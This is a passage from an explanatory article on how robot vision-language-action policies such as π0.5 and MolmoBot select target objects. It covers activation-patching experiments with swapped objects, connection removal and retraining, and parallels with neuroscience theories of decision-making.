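The edit worked on four of the five architectures. All of them except SmolVLA ran on LIBERO-Goal, so different edits produced different tasks from very similar images. The edit failed on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language pathway, though another form of edit might work.

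But an instructive edit can come before the selection. In π0.5, the edit succeeded at layers 2 and 5 of the vision-language model, after a pilot had failed at layers 9 and 13. Editing the instruction tokens that early is close to typing the instruction back in. In terms of the toy policy, the edit supplies the evidence, and the selector could be anywhere downstream, including in the expert.

### Swapping the objects

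Finding out what happens downstream requires separating the policy's target object from that object's location. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (October 2026) does this in π0.5 and two other VLAs, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. It uses pairs of scenes in which two objects swap places, and patches activations from one run into another at the first step of an episode.

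Suppose the recipient run shows an apple to the left of a banana, and the instruction asks for the apple. Without patching, the arm goes left. The patched activations might encode the layout of the scene, the identity of the requested object, or the location of the target. Each possibility predicts different results across three kinds of donor run.

| Donor run | If the patch carries the layout | If it carries the object's identity | If it carries the target's location |
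|---|---|---|---|
| A: objects swapped, "banana" (now on the left) | Right | Right | Left |
| B: same scene, "banana" (on the right) | Left | Right | Right |
| C: objects swapped, "apple" (now on the right) | Right | Left | Right |

Donor A is the most useful for telling identity from location, because its arm also goes left, but for a different object. If the patch carries "banana", the recipient's arm should go right, where the banana is in the recipient's scene, but if the patch carries "left", the arm should still go left.

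To measure the result, the researchers worked out the path that the policy's predicted actions would produce in three runs: the original run, the patched run, and a reference run in the original scene with an instruction to pick up the other object. Write *m* for the patched path minus the original one, and *d* for the reference path minus the original one. The normalised trajectory shift is

$$E = \frac{m \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

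*E* is 0 if the patch has no effect in the direction of the other object and 1 if it moves the path all the way there.

For simplicity, reduce each path to a single point. Say the original run reaches (0, 0), the reference run reaches (20, 0) and the patched run reaches (12, 9), in centimetres. Then

$$E = \frac{12 \times 20 + 9 \times 0}{20^2} = 0.6$$

The 9 cm of sideways movement doesn't count, so the researchers also measured total displacement and found that the same layers had the largest effects. Averaging is a bigger problem for questions about selection. As with the toy policy, a mean *E* of 0.6 could come from either a blend or a switch, and the only way to distinguish them is to look at individual runs.

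In the early layers, patching the noun in the instruction transferred the object's identity but not its location. A "banana" token from a scene with the banana on the left sent the recipient's arm to the banana on its right. Patching image tokens in these layers had the effects expected if they carried the scene's layout. In deeper layers, patching the text tokens transferred the target's location, even when donor and recipient had the same instruction, so those tokens had evidently picked up the object's location by then.

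The displaced-object test needed an earlier intervention like this one. The arm closed on empty space at the object's old position when Grant and colleagues replayed the expert's last layers, but after the October researchers patched the noun early, the later layers found the named object in the current scene. Policies of this kind can therefore recompute a target's position, at least at the start of an episode.

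The information ended up in different places depending on the architecture. In MolmoAct2, four tokens at layer 18, including the noun and the full stop after the task, retained 89% of the effect of patching all the text. In π0.5, some image tokens also carried the location, because image tokens in that model can attend to the instruction. In the other two models they can't, so changing only the instruction leaves the image tokens unchanged.

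### The narrow band that the expert reads

In all three models, every block of the action expert can read from the vision-language model. The researchers left the vision-language model alone and patched only what individual blocks received from it. Donors B and C, whose targets are in the other location, gave these average shifts:

- In MolmoBot, patching the connection at layer 24 alone gave an *E* of over 0.5, and patching three neighbouring connections gave nearly 0.7.
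- In π0.5, the best single connection gave over 0.35 and the best three gave over 0.7.
- In MolmoAct2, the figures were nearly 0.3 and over 0.4.

Most connections outside this narrow band, which the researchers call the action-conditioning interface, had little effect. With donor A, whose target is in the same place, the shift was at most 0.022 at any connection. So the interface seems to carry the target's location rather than its identity.

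A patch from donor A could also send the arm left if the interface passed on the object's identity and the scene's layout separately and the expert combined them, because the patch would supply both "banana" and a layout with the banana on the left. To test this, the researchers patched the image tokens, the noun or all the text separately at the interface layers. If the expert had been combining separate pieces, patching in only one of donor A's pieces should have redirected the arm, but the shift stayed at 0.05 or below. With donors B and C, it reached 0.42 to 0.88.

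Patching every connection except the strongest ones still had an appreciable effect, so the band is not the only route. The patched activity could be a coordinate or the beginnings of a plan for a particular movement. Either way, the result changes the proposed division of labour. Grant and colleagues hold that the expert contains the coordinates, but in these models the vision-language model has already computed the target's location before the expert reads from it.

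### Removing connections and retraining

The October researchers also permanently removed connections and trained the network without them. This is the closest equivalent in a neural policy to a lesion followed by relearning. Zeroing a layer in a frozen policy can't reproduce the relearning.

MolmoBot was tested in 3,000 simulated episodes, 1,000 for each of three kinds of task. Some versions were trained with the reduced connections from the start, like an animal that loses a brain area before training. Others started as the released model and were trained for another 50,000 steps, like an animal that practises after a lesion.

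| Connections kept | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Released model | 46.9% |
| Layers 23–25 | Reduced from the start | 46.7% |
| Layer 24 | Reduced from the start | 45.6% |
| Layers 23–25 | Reduced, then 50,000 more steps | 45.1% |
| Layer 24 | Reduced, then 50,000 more steps | 44.5% |
| Layer 12 | Reduced, then 50,000 more steps | 17.8% |

Three of the 36 connections are sufficient for a policy that learns to use them. The reduced policy completes whole tasks, including grasping and placing, as often as the full one.

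This result doesn't show that the released model uses only those three connections, because a network that has lost 33 may learn in training to send information through the remaining three that it used to send elsewhere. Likewise, rats that learn a task after a lesion show that the rest of the brain can learn it, but an intact rat may do it differently. The evidence about the released model comes from the patching, which found the target's location at layer 24 before anyone removed any connections, and the two experiments together are more convincing than either alone.

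The result for layer 12 shows that the choice of connection matters. With the same extra training, performance is 17.8% with the layer 12 connection and 44.5% with the layer 24 connection. But an expert that reads only layer 12 also loses everything the vision-language model computes after that layer. Its poor performance could come from having half as many layers to compute the target, rather than from reading the wrong part of a finished computation. Keeping a single connection well after layer 25 would separate these explanations, because the vision-language model would have finished that computation by then.

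On a physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials when its expert could read only layers 14 to 16, and in 64 of 100 when it could read all 18. With so few trials, a real difference of ten points in either direction would be easy to miss. The restricted policy's successful trials were also faster, averaging 26.5 seconds across the tasks compared with 34.9. The researchers attribute this to how the policy carried out the task, since the computation was hardly any quicker. If the difference in time is real, the expert's connections to the other layers influence the movement, even if the policy can succeed without them.

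### How far the division of labour holds

**For a named object at the start of an episode, there is good evidence that the vision-language model selects the target before the expert acts.** The goal edits and the swapped objects both support this. An early change to the instruction's representation changes which object is targeted, and by the time the expert reads from the vision-language model, the target is represented as a location. Two independent groups, using different models and methods, found that the noun or instruction influences the policy early.

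There is much less evidence for the other half of the claim, that the expert only executes. Nearly all the results show what the expert receives, and they provide little evidence about what it could select if its input were less definite. In the swapped-object experiments, every instruction named exactly one of the two objects in view, so the policy had to look up that object's location but never had to choose between the two. A monkey watching dots that move in no particular direction does have to choose, because the stimulus favors neither option.

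In the October experiments, changing the noun in π0.5's instruction redirected its arm. But when Grant and colleagues changed only the object's name in π0.5's instruction, they found no significant change in where the hand ended up, in 220 episodes on LIBERO-Object and 180 on LIBERO-Goal. Fine-tuning may explain the difference. Training on a few fixed LIBERO scenes could teach a policy to rely on whole familiar instructions, so that changing one noun has little effect. If so, where selection takes place could depend on a policy's training as well as its architecture.

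The main alternative is that no single part selects the action. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek, who ran the token experiment with Thura, has argued since 2007 that the brain works this way, a view he calls the affordance competition hypothesis. On this account, the brain begins preparing several actions at once, in the same areas that will later guide the movement, rather than first deciding what to do and then planning how to do it. The actions compete in those areas while other areas bias the competition. A choice is complete when activity across these areas has settled on one action.

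The inactivation results fit the idea of a distributed competition fairly well. Silencing LIP temporarily biases decisions, silencing the superior colliculus changes when the animal commits, and other areas can partly compensate. Jeurissen and colleagues list five areas whose neurons represent both the developing decision and the resulting saccade. A distributed competition would also explain why neuroscientists find decision signals in almost every area they examine, often in ones the animal can do without. But this hypothesis is easy to fit to mixed results, so to be testable it has to predict which combinations of areas an animal can't lose and how perturbing one area should change activity in the others.

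π0.5 can't work quite as Cisek describes, because its information flows mostly one way. The vision-language model finishes before the expert starts, and the expert can affect it only by moving the arm and so changing the next images. In the brain, motor areas send signals back to the areas that drive them. Within a single forward pass, a competition in π0.5 can spread over many tokens and layers, but it can't go back and forth between the two modules.

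The expert could still do some of the selecting, because its random starting numbers can lead to different movements. If the instruction is "pick up the apple" and there are two apples, the vision-language model may pass on both locations, and the random numbers may determine which apple the arm goes to. A policy could then make instructed choices in one module and free choices in another. Similarly, silencing LIP in Katz and colleagues' monkeys left them able to judge motion but changed which target they picked when either would do.

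One could easily test this by placing two identical apples at equal distances from the arm, computing the vision-language model's activations once, and running the expert from those activations with several hundred sets of random numbers. If the arm always goes to the same apple, either the activations already determine the choice or the expert has a fixed bias. Repeating the test with small changes to the apples' positions would help distinguish these explanations. If the arm reaches cleanly for one apple on some runs and for the other on the rest, the choice takes place in the expert, and patching its ten corrections one at a time could show when.
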